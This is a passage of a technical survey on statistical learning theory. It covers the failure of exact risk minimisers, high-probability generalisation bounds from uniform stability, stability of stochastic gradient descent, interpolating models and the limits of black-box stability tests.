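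Feldman's lower bound shows that some exact minimiser fails when n is small compared with d, but in his problem h = 0 is also an exact minimiser and predicts well. He asked whether every exact minimiser can fail when d is proportional to n. Burla and Livni answered yes in February 2026. For every n they construct a convex problem in dimension 6n on which, with probability at least ½, every hypothesis whose slack is at most a constant times n^(−3/2) has excess risk above a fixed constant. The exact minimiser is unique, so no tie-breaking rule can avoid the failure.

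Burla and Livni's construction starts from Feldman's. The examples are indices from 1 to 2n, and an error-correcting code assigns a well-separated vector to every subset of the indices. Moving towards a subset's vector raises the loss on the indices in that subset. For any sample, the vector for the unseen indices therefore does well on the training data and badly on at least half of all new examples. To make the minimiser move towards this vector, they add a block of coordinates and a linear term that makes the minimiser record the sampled indices in those coordinates. A further convex term lowers the loss for moving towards the vector for the indices that were not recorded, so the exact minimiser overfits.

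The same losses are strongly convex, with λ of order n^(−3/2), so the example also tests the stability bound. If every loss is λ-strongly convex, exact ERM, which has no slack, has mean excess risk at most 4L²/(λn). For λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), Burla and Livni prove a lower bound of order 1/(λn^(3/2)), which is smaller by a factor of √n. The true rate in this range is unknown. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1/n, for instance, the stability bound is 4L², which is useless, while the lower bound is of order 0.01. For λ above 1/√n, they state that the correct order is 1/(λn).

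How much slack a rule needs to learn is also only partly known. The ridge rule has slack of order 1/√n and learns every problem of this kind, but for some problems no rule with slack of order n^(−3/2) learns. At n = 10,000 these are 0.01 and 0.000001, ignoring constants. Burla and Livni leave open whether there is a convex problem that no almost-minimiser with slack between the two can learn.

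## High-probability bounds from uniform stability

With 80,000 examples, the ridge rule's mean excess risk is at most 0.01. This bound would still hold if the excess risk were 0 on 99% of training sets and 1 on the rest, and a practitioner usually has only one training set. A more useful bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and grows slowly as δ shrinks. Uniform stability is enough to guarantee such a bound, but average forms of stability are not, even for exact ERM.

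### A stable minimiser that sometimes fails completely

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem in which each example consists of a number x, uniform on [0, 1], and two independent fair signs y and z, each +1 or −1. Two hypotheses are good. One has loss y and the other −y, so both have expected risk 0. Each bad hypothesis consists of a sign s and a non-empty set of k numbers. Its loss is s·z/(2k) if x is in the set and 1 otherwise. A new x almost surely lies outside the set, so every bad hypothesis has expected risk 1.

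Let Y and Z be the sums of the signs y and z over the sample. If Y is not 0, one of the good hypotheses has total loss −|Y|, which is at most −1, while no bad hypothesis has a total loss below −½, so ERM returns a good hypothesis. If Y = 0, both good hypotheses have total loss 0. The bad hypothesis whose set is exactly the n training inputs has total loss s·Z/(2n). If Z is not 0, this loss is negative for one choice of s, so ERM returns a bad hypothesis, with excess risk 1.

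Y can be 0 only if n is even, and the probability that Y = 0 is then about 0.80/√n. With 10,000 examples, ERM fails completely on about 0.8% of samples, although its mean excess risk is only 0.008 and its average replace-one stability is also of order 1/√n. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million takes about 6 × 10^11 examples. ERM is not uniformly stable here, because if Y = 2, changing a single y from +1 to −1 can change the loss at a new point from −1 to 1.

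Small values of δ matter in practice because people usually train more than once. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, give the example of training with many settings and keeping the result with the lowest empirical risk. For the generalisation bound to hold for 100 settings at once with probability at least 99%, a union bound requires δ = 0.0001 for each.

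A general remedy is to change the algorithm. For δ = 0.01, split the sample into seven equal parts, train separately on six of them, and keep the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the seventh. By Markov's inequality, a run has excess risk above e times its mean with probability at most 1/e, so all six do with probability at most e^(−6), or 0.0025. In the example above, with 10,000 examples, all six runs fail with probability of about 10^(−10). The cost is that each run uses only a seventh of the data. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state a general bound for this method, but their test-error term has n where it should have the size of the test part.)

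### McDiarmid's inequality

Uniform stability gives an exponential tail without changing the algorithm. The main tool is McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function that depends only a little on each example. Suppose that replacing example i changes F(S) by at most c_i, whatever the other examples are. If the examples are independent, then for every ε > 0

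P(F(S) − E F(S) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/(c_1² + … + c_n²))

For the average of n independent losses in [0, M], each c_i is M/n, and McDiarmid's inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. The inequality can fail if the variables are exchangeable but not independent. For example, suppose we record one fair coin flip as 0 or 1 and copy it n times. Replacing one entry changes the average by at most 1/n, but the average is always 0 or 1, so it does not concentrate around its mean of 1/2.

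Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the inequality to the gap G(S). Let β be the uniform stability constant under replacement.

1. Replacing z_i changes the loss at every point by at most β, so it changes the expected risk by at most β.
2. In the empirical risk, the losses at the n − 1 remaining examples change by at most β each. The loss at position i may change by as much as M, because the example there is different. The empirical risk therefore changes by at most β + M/n.
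3. Together, the gap changes by at most 2β + M/n, so the sum of the c_i² is at most n·(2β + M/n)².
4. By the replace-one identity, the mean gap is at most β.

Setting the right-hand side of McDiarmid's inequality equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G(S) ≤ β + (2nβ + M)·√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

None of these steps uses symmetry. The published version has 2β and 4nβ in place of β and 2nβ, because Bousquet and Elisseeff define β by removing an example. They prove an almost identical bound for the leave-one-out error.

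For the sample mean of coin flips, β is at most 2/n and M = 1, so 2nβ + M is at most 5. With 10,000 flips, the bound is 0.061 at δ = 0.05 and 0.098 at δ = 0.0005. The Chebyshev bound for a fair coin rises from 0.089 to 0.89 between the same two values of δ.

The bound is much weaker if β shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For β = 1/√n and M = 1, the term 2nβ·√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) equals √(2·log(1/δ)), which does not depend on n. At δ = 0.01 this term is 3.03, although the gap can never exceed 1. For any δ below about 0.6, the bound stays above 1 at every n.

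This case matters because the bound on the ridge rule's mean excess risk is smallest when β is of order 1/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem therefore gives no useful high-probability bound at the value of λ that minimises the mean bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conjectured that a good high-probability bound existed there too.

### A sum of weakly dependent terms

The loss of a factor √n is easiest to see after rewriting the gap as a sum, as Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, do. For each i, define

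g_i(S) = E[R(A(S^(i))) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i)], averaging over the fresh example z_i′ only

In words, train with a fresh example in place of z_i, then test on z_i. These terms have four useful properties:

- Given the other examples, g_i has mean 0 over the draw of z_i, because A(S^(i)) does not depend on z_i.
- |g_i| is at most M.
- Replacing any other example z_j changes g_i by at most 2β.
- The gap G(S) differs from (1/n)·Σ_i g_i by at most 2β, because going from A(S) to A(S^(i)) changes both the expected risk and the loss at z_i by at most β.

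For different i and j, the mean of g_i·g_j is at most 4β² in absolute value. Let g_i′ be g_i with z_j replaced by a fresh example, and let g_j′ be g_j with z_i replaced by a fresh example. When (g_i − g_i′)·(g_j − g_j′) is expanded, every term except g_i·g_j has mean 0 over the draw of z_i or z_j, so the whole product has the same mean as g_i·g_j. Each bracket is at most 2β in absolute value, which gives the bound.

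So for β = 1/√n the correlations between terms are at most of order 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't use this. As Bousquet and colleagues point out, the 2002 argument would give the same bound even if the parts of the g_i that depend on the other examples were n copies of a single random variable. Each part can be of size β√n. The average of n identical copies can be that large too, but the average of n nearly uncorrelated parts is only of size β. This gives the second-moment bound of order β² + M²/n, though extending it to small δ takes more work.

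The fair coin gives an explicit case. Write ε_i = 2z_i − 1, so that heads is +1 and tails is −1. For the sample mean,

g_i = ε_i·(Σ_{j≠i} ε_j)/(2n)

and the sum of the g_i is 2n·(z̄ − ½)² − ½. The exact value of n·G(S) is 2n·(z̄ − ½)², so the rewriting is off by only ½. Since |z̄ − ½| exceeds √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ, the gap is at most log(2/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The square makes the gap grow with log(1/δ) itself, and not with its square root.

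### From a factor of √n to a factor of log n

The first improvement on the 2002 bound came from Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. For M = 1 they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G(S) ≤ 8·√((2β + 1/n)·log(8/δ))

For β = 1/√n, this shrinks like n^(−1/4). Their proof borrows from differential privacy, the theory of algorithms whose output reveals little about any one person's data. It uses many hypothetical runs of the algorithm, each on an independent sample. If large gaps were not rare, the largest gap among these runs would usually be large. But a randomised procedure can stably select a run whose gap is nearly the largest. The selected run then comes from a stable algorithm, so its mean gap must be small, and large gaps must be rare.

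Feldman and Vondrák later gave a shorter proof of the same rate. Divide the sample into blocks of k examples. The gap is the average, over blocks, of the expected risk minus the mean loss on the block. With everything outside one block held fixed, A is an algorithm trained on k examples, still with stability β. By McDiarmid's inequality, its gap is at most of order (β√k + M/√k)·√log(1/δ). Smaller blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. At k = M/β, both terms equal √(βM). With β = 0.01 and M = 1, the blocks have 100 examples and each term is 0.1.

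Their 2019 paper combines this step with another that subtracts conditional means and cuts off extreme values. Repeating the pair about log n times gives a bound of order

β·log n·log(n/δ) + M·√(log(1/δ)/n)

Bousquet and colleagues replaced log(n/δ) with log(1/δ) and simplified the proof by working with moments. For a random variable X, let ‖X‖_p = (E|X|^p)^(1/p). Markov's inequality gives P(|X| > e·‖X‖_p) ≤ e^(−p), so setting p = log(1/δ) gives |X| ≤ e·‖X‖_p with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound grows like √log(1/δ) if ‖X‖_p grows like √p, as it does for a Gaussian variable, and like log(1/δ) if ‖X‖_p grows like p.

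Their theorem concerns any functions g_i of independent variables such that g_i has mean 0 given the other variables, its mean given z_i is at most M in absolute value, and replacing any other variable changes it by at most b. For p ≥ 2,

‖Σ_i g_i‖_p ≤ 12√2·p·n·b·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 4M·√(pn)

The proof averages out the other variables in stages. It first removes each g_i's dependence on one neighbour of z_i, then on the other members of its block of four, then of eight, and so on until g_i depends only on z_i. Removing the dependence on k further variables changes g_i by order b·√(pk). Within a block of k terms, these changes are independent once the variables outside the block are fixed, so their sum is larger than a single change by a factor of order √(pk), giving order pkb. Adding the n/k blocks gives order pnb for every k. The bound has a logarithmic factor because there are about log₂ n stages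 and each contributes a term of this order.

### Removing the logarithm

The second moment has no such logarithm, so Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the higher moments need it. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved in August 2026 that they do not:

‖Σ_i g_i‖_p ≤ 16·p·n·b + M·√(2pn)

Each g_i is the sum of its mean given z_i and a remainder h_i. The conditional means are independent and bounded, so they contribute the term with M. The remainder h_i has mean 0 given z_i, and it also has mean 0 given all the variables except z_i. The main step is to bound the sum of these remainders without going through stages.

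Suppose first that the variables are fair signs ε_1, …, ε_n. The two conditions then force h_i to have the form ε_i·q_i, where q_i depends only on the other signs and has mean 0. To control all moments of the sum together, it is enough to bound the mean of exp(t·|Σ_i h_i|) by a constant, with t equal to a small constant divided by nb. Elementary inequalities reduce this to bounding a mean of sums of squares, which standard tools handle, and the quantity

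E Π_i (1 + ε_i·a_i(ε)), where a_i = ±2t·q_i

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen interpret this product as the expected number of fixed points of a random map. The map uses thresholds U_1, …, U_n, which are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and sends each sign vector x to the vector whose entry i is +1 if U_i ≤ a_i(x) and −1 otherwise. The probability that x maps to itself is the product of the factors (1 + x_i·a_i(x))/2, and summing this probability over all 2^n vectors gives the quantity above.

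If every a_i were constant, the map would send all vectors to the same place and have exactly one fixed point. Here the a_i are nearly constant: flipping one sign changes a_i by at most 2c/n, where c = 1/(2e + 2), or about 0.134. Suppose x is a fixed point and y differs from it in s places. For y to be fixed too, U_i must lie between a_i(x) and a_i(y) at each of these places. Since a_i does not depend on sign i, this interval has length at most 2c(s − 1)/n. Given that x is fixed, the probability that y is too is therefore at most

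(2c(s − 1)/((1 − c)n))^s

There are at most (en/s)^s such vectors y, so the powers of n cancel. The sum over s converges to a value below 1.7 for every n, so for each fixed point there are, on average, fewer than 1.7 other fixed points. A short calculation then shows that the expected number of fixed points is at most about 6.4 in any dimension.

For variables that are not signs, the proof pairs each z_i with an independent copy and uses a fair coin toss to choose between them. With the pairs held fixed, only the coin tosses are random, so the result for signs applies. The means are then not exactly 0, but correcting for this adds only another term of order pnb.

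In the learning problem b = 2β, and dividing by n and allowing 2β for the rewriting gives ‖G(S)‖_p ≤ 33pβ + M·√(2p/n). With p = log(1/δ), this means that for δ ≤ e^(−2), or about 0.135,

|G(S)| ≤ e·[33β·log(1/δ) + M·√(2·log(1/δ)/n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The published tail bound has log(e²/δ) in place of log(1/δ), which makes it valid for every δ but somewhat larger. Up to constants, the new bound also covers the one from 2018. The gap never exceeds M, and the smaller of M and β·log(1/δ) is at most √(βM·log(1/δ)).

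### A learner that attains the bound

The term M·√(log(1/δ)/n) is unavoidable, since even a rule that ignores its data has that much sampling noise. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructed stable algorithms whose gap is of order β + M/√n with constant probability. This result left open whether the stability term has to grow with log(1/δ).

Bousquet and colleagues had shown that it must grow for general functions g_i. Their example is g_i = M·ε_i + (b/2)·ε_i·Σ_{j≠i} ε_j, whose second term is the formula for the coin with b = 1/n. But these functions reach values of order nb, which is √n when b = 1/√n, so they cannot come from a learning algorithm whose loss stays below a fixed M.

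Dewasurendra explains why limiting the size of the predictions does not work. Let the examples be fair signs with sum T, and let the prediction be proportional to βT. The gap is then about βT²/n, which reaches the order of βp with probability about e^(−p). The prediction is then of order β√(np), so clipping it to the range of the loss takes effect once p is of order M²/(β²n). This is also where βp starts to exceed M·√(p/n), so clipping removes the part of the tail that the construction relies on.

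Dewasurendra's solution, also from August 2026, gives each example a very large number of independent signs, or features. The construction for a single value of p works as follows.

1. The score of a feature is the sum of its signs over the sample. A given feature reaches a score of n/4 with some tiny probability q, at most e^(−n/32). With about 8e^(−p/2)/q features, exactly one of them reaches this score with probability of order e^(−p/2).
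2. The algorithm gives feature j a weight a_j. The weight is 0 up to a score of n/4 − p/8 and then rises by β/2 per unit of score to a maximum of βp/16. Replacing an example changes a score by at most 2, so it changes each weight by at most β, however many features there are.
3. The prediction on an example with signs x is M/2 − H(x)/4, where H(x) = max_j a_j·x_j − max_j (−a_j·x_j). The label is always 0 and the loss is the absolute error, so the loss equals the prediction. A replacement changes H by at most 2β and the loss by at most β/2.
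4. Reversing all the signs in x reverses the sign of H. On a fresh example H therefore has mean 0, and the expected risk is M/2 for every sample.
5. If one feature reaches n/4 and the others have weight 0, then H(x) is that feature's weight times its sign. The sign averages at least ¼ over the training examples, so the empirical risk is below M/2 by at least ¼ · βp/16 · ¼ = βp/256.

The loss stays in range because only the largest weights enter H, and these weights are at most M/16 when p ≤ M/β. This example uses a rare event among many features instead of the large prediction that made the simpler example fail.

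To cover all confidence levels with one algorithm, Dewasurendra uses groups of features for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on. When a feature in one group reaches its maximum, features from the groups for smaller p have at most a quarter of its weight, and those from groups for larger p are very unlikely to have any. Two further terms in the prediction provide a gap of order β at moderate confidence and ordinary sampling noise. The result is a single uniformly stable algorithm with

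P(G(S) ≥ c_1·min{M, βp + M·√(p/n)}) ≥ e^(−p)

for every p between 1 and c_0·n, where c_0 and c_1 are constants. This matches the upper bound for every δ from e^(−1) down to e^(−c_0·n). The algorithm is deterministic, and it is symmetric because it depends on the sample only through sums, so neither property can improve the general bound.

The problem is far from realistic, because with 4,096 examples the group for p = 16 alone needs about 10^55 features. Dewasurendra does not claim that every such problem needs so many, and a limit on the dimension might allow a smaller tail. But a proof that uses only β and M has to keep the term β·log(1/δ).

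### What the constants amount to

The bounds match only up to constants, and those constants are far apart. For small δ, the coefficient of β·log(1/δ) is 33e, or about 90, in the upper bound, while the full construction guarantees a coefficient of only about 0.0004. The table lists the upper bounds in order. Its last two columns set β = 1/√n and M = 1, and the last also sets δ = 0.01.

| Date | Order of the bound | Rate in n | Falls below 1 at |
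|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | (β√n + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | constant | never |
| 2018 | (√(βM) + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | n^(−1/4) | n ≈ 733,000 |
| February 2019 | β·log n·log(n/δ) + M·√(log(1/δ)/n) | (log n)²/√n | constant not given |
| October 2019 | β·log n·log(1/δ) + M·√(log(1/δ)/n) | (log n)/√n | n ≈ 132 million |
| August 2026 | β·log(1/δ) + M·√(log(1/δ)/n) | 1/√n | n ≈ 178,000 |

The last entry follows from log(1/δ) = 4.605. The new bound is then

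e·(33 × 4.605 + √9.21)/√n = e·(152.0 + 3.0)/√n ≈ 421/√n

which equals 1 at n ≈ 178,000. With log(e²/δ), as published, the figure is about 363,000. Even with a million examples the bound is 0.42, while the mean gap is at most β = 0.001.

The old bound is better for very stable algorithms. Take β = 2/n and n = 10,000, as for the sample mean:

- **2002:** 0.0002 + 5 × √(4.605/20,000) = 0.0002 + 0.0759 ≈ 0.076
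- **2026:** e·(33 × 0.0002 × 4.605 + √(9.21/10,000)) = e·(0.0304 + 0.0303) ≈ 0.165

The 2002 bound covers only positive gaps, but extending it to both signs raises it only to 0.082. It also stays smaller as n grows. For large n it approaches 7.6/√n and the new bound approaches 8.2/√n, because the new proof has a larger constant in front of the sampling noise. If β = c/n, the new bound eventually becomes smaller only when c exceeds e − ½, or about 2.2. Both bounds are far above the true gap, which is below 0.0004 on 99% of samples when the coin is fair.

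For the ridge rule, a larger λ makes β smaller, so the comparison should allow λ to change. Feldman and Vondrák proved Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' conjecture in 2019 by setting λ = (log n)/√n, which gives an excess risk of order log(n/δ)/√n. With the 2026 bound, λ can be proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), which gives an excess risk of the same order, with no separate factor of log n. With the 2002 bound, λ can be of order n^(−1/4), but the excess risk then shrinks only at that rate. For a million examples, L = B = M = 1 and the best λ for each bound, the excess risk is at most 0.16 by the 2002 bound and 0.067 by the 2026 bound, with probability at least 0.98.

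### Faster rates and unbounded losses

The sampling noise of order M/√n limits any bound on the gap, but it need not limit the excess risk. If the returned hypothesis h is close to a best hypothesis h*, their losses on the same examples rise and fall together, and most of the noise cancels in the comparison. A Bernstein condition makes this precise by requiring, for some constant C and every h in the class,

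E[ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z)]² ≤ C·(R(h) − R*)

For the fair coin with squared loss, the left side is u² + u⁴ with u = h − ½, and the excess risk is u², so C = 1.25 is enough. If the losses are L-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex, the condition holds with C = 2L²/λ.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, use a version of the Bernstein condition that allows several best hypotheses, so h* can depend on h. Together with uniform stability, it gives a nearly optimal high-probability bound on the excess risk of ERM with strongly convex Lipschitz losses, at a rate of about 1/n instead of 1/√n. For example, the sample mean of 10,000 fair coin flips has excess risk below 0.0002 on 99% of samples, while the gap between empirical and true risk for a rule that always predicts heads is typically about 0.004.

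All the exponential bounds above also need the upper limit M on the loss, which the logistic loss does not have when the weights are unrestricted. *Stability beyond Bounded Differences* (Dewasurendra, Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit on the effect of replacing one example with a limit on the p-th moment of that effect. The resulting tail bound is Gaussian for moderate deviations and falls only like a power of the deviation for large ones. Some weakening is inevitable, because if the loss has a heavy tail, even the average loss of a fixed hypothesis has one.

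## Gradient training and interpolating models under these definitions

The stability proof for the ridge rule relies on an exact minimiser, and extending its guarantee to an approximate minimiser required an accuracy of about 10^(−8). Most large models are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which runs for a set number of steps and often stops far from any minimiser. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) showed that SGD can be uniformly stable without a penalty, because each example has little influence on a short run.

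### Two runs on neighbouring samples

At step t, SGD picks an index i_t and moves the weights w against the gradient of the loss on that one example:

w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t·∇ℓ(w_t, z_{i_t})

The indices are either independent uniform draws or repeated passes in a random order, so the algorithm is symmetric in distribution. Since its output is random, Hardt and colleagues average the loss over the indices before comparing, so uniform stability now requires

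|E_A ℓ(A(S), z) − E_A ℓ(A(S^(i)), z)| ≤ β

where E_A averages over the algorithm's randomness only. The replace-one identity holds for losses averaged in this way, so β still bounds the mean gap.

Suppose the loss is convex in w, L-Lipschitz and K-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. Let every step size be at most 2/K. We run SGD on S and on S^(i) with the same starting point and the same indices, and let u_t be the difference between the two weight vectors at step t.

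1. With probability 1 − 1/n, step t uses an example that both samples share. Let g be the difference between the two gradients. The squared distance becomes ‖u_t‖² − 2α_t·⟨g, u_t⟩ + α_t²·‖g‖², where ⟨g, u_t⟩ is the inner product. For a convex K-smooth loss, ⟨g, u_t⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/K. The squared distance is then at most ‖u_t‖² − α_t·(2/K − α_t)·‖g‖², so the runs do not move apart.
2. With probability 1/n, step t uses example i, which differs between the samples. Each gradient has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2α_t·L.
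3. Averaging the two cases and adding up the steps gives a mean final distance of at most (2L/n)·Σ_t α_t.
4. The loss is L-Lipschitz, so β ≤ (2L²/n)·Σ_t α_t.

For logistic regression with inputs of norm at most 1, L = 1 and K = ¼, so the proof holds for step sizes up to 8. Five passes over 10,000 examples with step size 0.01 make 50,000 steps, and the step sizes sum to 500. The bound is 2 × 500/10,000 = 0.1, regardless of the number of weights.

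The first step needs both of its conditions, because if either fails, a gradient update can move two weights further apart. The loss |w| is convex but not smooth. With step size 0.1, the weights 0.01 and −0.01 move to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. For the smooth loss Kw²/2, each update multiplies the distance by |1 − αK|, which exceeds 1 when the step size α is greater than 2/K.

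If every loss is also λ-strongly convex, a step on the same example brings the two runs closer together. Hardt and colleagues use this to show that β ≤ 2L²/(λn) for a small constant step size and any number of steps. The coin example with squared loss has L = K = λ = 2. For 10,000 flips and one pass with step size 0.01, the convex bound is 0.08 and the strongly convex bound is 0.0004. The exact mean distance between the runs is at most 1/n, so β ≤ 0.0002.

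Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) note in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* that the same argument works for fixed indices: the effect of replacing example i is at most 2L² times the sum of the sizes of the steps that use it. With a constant step size α, k complete passes in a fixed order use every example k times, so β ≤ 2L²kα. This is the same value as before, although the algorithm is deterministic and not symmetric. The high-probability bounds then apply to the individual run, whereas with random indices they apply to the loss averaged over runs.

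### How close the run comes to a minimiser

SGD is also an almost-minimiser under suitable step sizes. Suppose the run starts within distance D of an empirical minimiser, uses a constant step size α and returns the average of its weight vectors. A classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin bounds its mean slack by D²/(2αT) + αL²/2 after T steps. Averaging the weights also halves the stability bound, to αTL²/n. Adding stability and slack, as for the ridge rule, gives

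E R(A(S)) − R* ≤ αTL²/n + D²/(2αT) + αL²/2

The best step size makes the right-hand side equal to DL·√(2/n + 1/T). For D = L = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.0173 after one pass, with a step size of 0.0058. Nine more passes lower it only to 0.0145 and require a step size of 0.0007. Both values are below the ridge rule's bound of 0.02. Older guarantees for SGD covered only a single pass because they needed a fresh example at every step, but the stability argument also covers multiple passes.

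### When the loss is not convex

The losses of neural networks are not convex in the weights, so a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by as much as 1 + α_t·K. Over a whole run, these factors can multiply to about exp(K·Σ_t α_t). For the logistic run, with K = ¼ and step sizes adding up to 500, this would be about 10^54.

Hardt and colleagues get around this in two ways. They require step sizes of at most c/t, so the product grows only like a power of T. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first meets the replaced example, which happens within t_0 steps with probability at most t_0/n. By then the steps are already small. For losses between 0 and 1 and the best choice of t_0, they obtain

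β ≤ (1 + 1/(cK))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(cK+1)) · T^(cK/(cK+1))

With c = K = L = 1, n = 10,000 and T = 50,000, the bound is 0.063. With K = 10 it is 2.2, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. The step sizes 1/t also shrink so quickly that they add up to only 11.4 over 50,000 steps. Two common training techniques improve the constants. Clipping gradients lowers L, and weight decay at rate μ replaces K with K − μ.

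*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) allows larger steps for homogeneous networks. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. Three layers of ReLU units without bias terms have H = 3, where a ReLU unit outputs the positive part of its input. Adding layers with normalised weights does not change H.

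The sign of the output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so Ma and colleagues measure all losses after rescaling the weights to length 1. A step of size α at w changes the direction as much as a step of size α·‖w‖^(H−2) on the unit sphere. Their loss, the positive part of −y times the output, makes the weights shrink during training. If ‖w‖ falls like 1/√t and H = 3, steps of order 1/√t correspond to steps of order 1/t on the sphere, which are small enough for the stability argument.

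The theorem assumes that H exceeds 2 and that, on the sphere, the loss is bounded, Lipschitz and approximately smooth. It also assumes that the lowest expected loss on the sphere, σ², is positive, as it is when labels are noisy, and that the training loss never falls below σ²/2. If the loss is also exactly smooth, the mean gap is at most of order T^(m/(m+1))/n, where m is at least 4(M + K/H)/σ² and M is the largest loss on the sphere. The theorem states that suitable step sizes exist, but not that every schedule of order 1/√t is suitable.

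The dependence on m weakens the bound. An illustrative loss in the paper has H = 3, σ² = 1, M = 2.8 and K = 17, so m is about 34. The number of steps must then grow slightly slower than n^1.03, which for a million examples is about 1.5 passes, ignoring constants. After one pass the bound is about 0.8, while the true gap is 0 because this loss is the same for every example. But when Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 images, the larger steps, of order 1/√t, gave faster training and better test accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

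### Models that fit the training data exactly

The lower limit on the training loss rules out networks that fit noisy training data perfectly. A model interpolates if its loss is 0 on every training example. With a non-negative loss, every such model is an exact empirical risk minimiser, so its slack is 0 whether or not it generalises well. Generalisation then depends on which of these models the algorithm picks.

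For exact ERM, the leave-one-out value is r_{n−1} − m_n, the mean expected risk after training on n − 1 examples minus the mean lowest empirical risk on n examples. Interpolation makes m_n zero, so the value is r_{n−1}. An interpolating rule is therefore stable in this sense exactly when it predicts almost perfectly. If the labels are noisy, so that R* is positive, no interpolating rule is stable, even a consistent one.

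In *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) asked which interpolating solution is most stable in least-squares regression. In the linear case with more coordinates than examples, every interpolating weight vector is w† + v, where w† is the shortest one and v is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Gradient descent from w = 0 converges to w† because every step is a linear combination of training inputs. Kernel regression is the same problem after a fixed function maps the inputs into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

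The proof bounds the change in squared loss at the removed example by the product of two factors. One grows with the norms of the solutions on S and S^\i, and the other is the distance between those solutions. Rangamani and colleagues show that their upper bounds on both factors are smallest when v = 0 for both samples. For the minimum-norm solution, the resulting bound depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue.

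The theorem shows that the minimum-norm rule minimises an upper bound on the stability value, not the value itself. The bound can be used to rank interpolating solutions, but it is too large to show that the rule is stable. If the kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1 and labels have a typical size of 1, the bound contains a term of order at least √n, so it does not tend to zero as n grows.

Their simulation has a similar limitation. It uses 200 examples with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, and the labels are an exact linear function w*·x. Lengthening v left the training error at 0 and raised the test error. But for such data, the mean expected risk of w† is (1 − 200/1,000)·‖w*‖², only 20% below that of always predicting 0. The true vector w* also interpolates and has an expected risk of 0, so the paper's remark that the minimum-norm solution has the best test error of all interpolating solutions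 is false as stated. Choosing w† is still sensible for someone who knows nothing about the direction of w*.

The condition number does capture a real effect. If the labels in this example have noise of variance s², the noise adds s²·n/(d − n − 1) to the mean excess risk of w†, where d is the number of coordinates. With d = 1,000, the noise adds 0.25s² for 200 examples and 9.1s² for 900. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix approaches zero as n approaches d, and more data then makes the predictions worse. Once n passes d, the error falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

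A low training loss can also improve the stability bound for SGD. When a non-negative K-smooth loss has value ℓ, its gradient has length at most √(2Kℓ), so SGD hardly moves on an example it already fits. This helps in step 2 of the two-run argument because each run's gradients are taken at examples from its own training sample. If the training loss in the logistic problem averages 0.01 over the five passes, the mean gradient length is at most √(2 × 0.25 × 0.01) ≈ 0.07 instead of 1, and the bound on the mean gap falls from 0.1 to 0.007. This argument averages over samples, so it does not improve β. Ma and colleagues use another averaged notion of stability to drop the Lipschitz assumption.

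### Testing for stability

The constants L and K are rarely known for a large network. An alternative is to measure stability by retraining on altered data, but Kim and Barber, in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, prove limits on any test that can run the algorithm but makes no assumptions about it or the data.

A simple construction shows the difficulty. An algorithm counts as unstable here if removing an example changes its prediction at a fresh input by more than some tolerance on over 10% of samples. We want a test that passes unstable algorithms at most 5% of the time. Let A be a perfectly stable algorithm, and let A′ agree with A unless the sample contains a particular hidden value, in which case removing an example changes the prediction by far more than the tolerance. We then add the hidden value to the data distribution with just enough probability that slightly more than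 10% of samples of size n contain it, which makes A′ unstable.

Suppose the tester has 10n examples. With probability about 0.9^10 = 0.35, none of them is the hidden value, and the tester cannot distinguish A′ from A. If the test passes A with probability p, it therefore passes A′ with probability at least 0.35p. The probability of passing A′ must not exceed 0.05, so p is at most about 0.14, and A fails the test at least about 86% of the time even if it is perfectly stable.

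With enough data, a crude test of stability is to draw 29 separate samples, remove one example from each, and pass the algorithm if no prediction changes by more than the tolerance after retraining. An unstable algorithm passes with probability below 0.9^29, or about 0.047, and a perfectly stable one always passes. But someone with 29 training sets would usually prefer to train on all of them together, and the test does not cover that sample size. The test also estimates only an average, and no amount of sampling can certify uniform stability for an unknown algorithm, because a single bad sample is enough to violate it.

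If examples are real numbers, a tester who makes finitely many guesses at the hidden value will almost surely miss it. Exhaustive search would find it in a finite example space, given enough computing time. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) therefore studies tests with limited computation. It proves that testing remains hard even if the tester sees the formula of every fitted model. Those formulas would not help in the construction above, because A and A′ return the same models until the hidden value appears.

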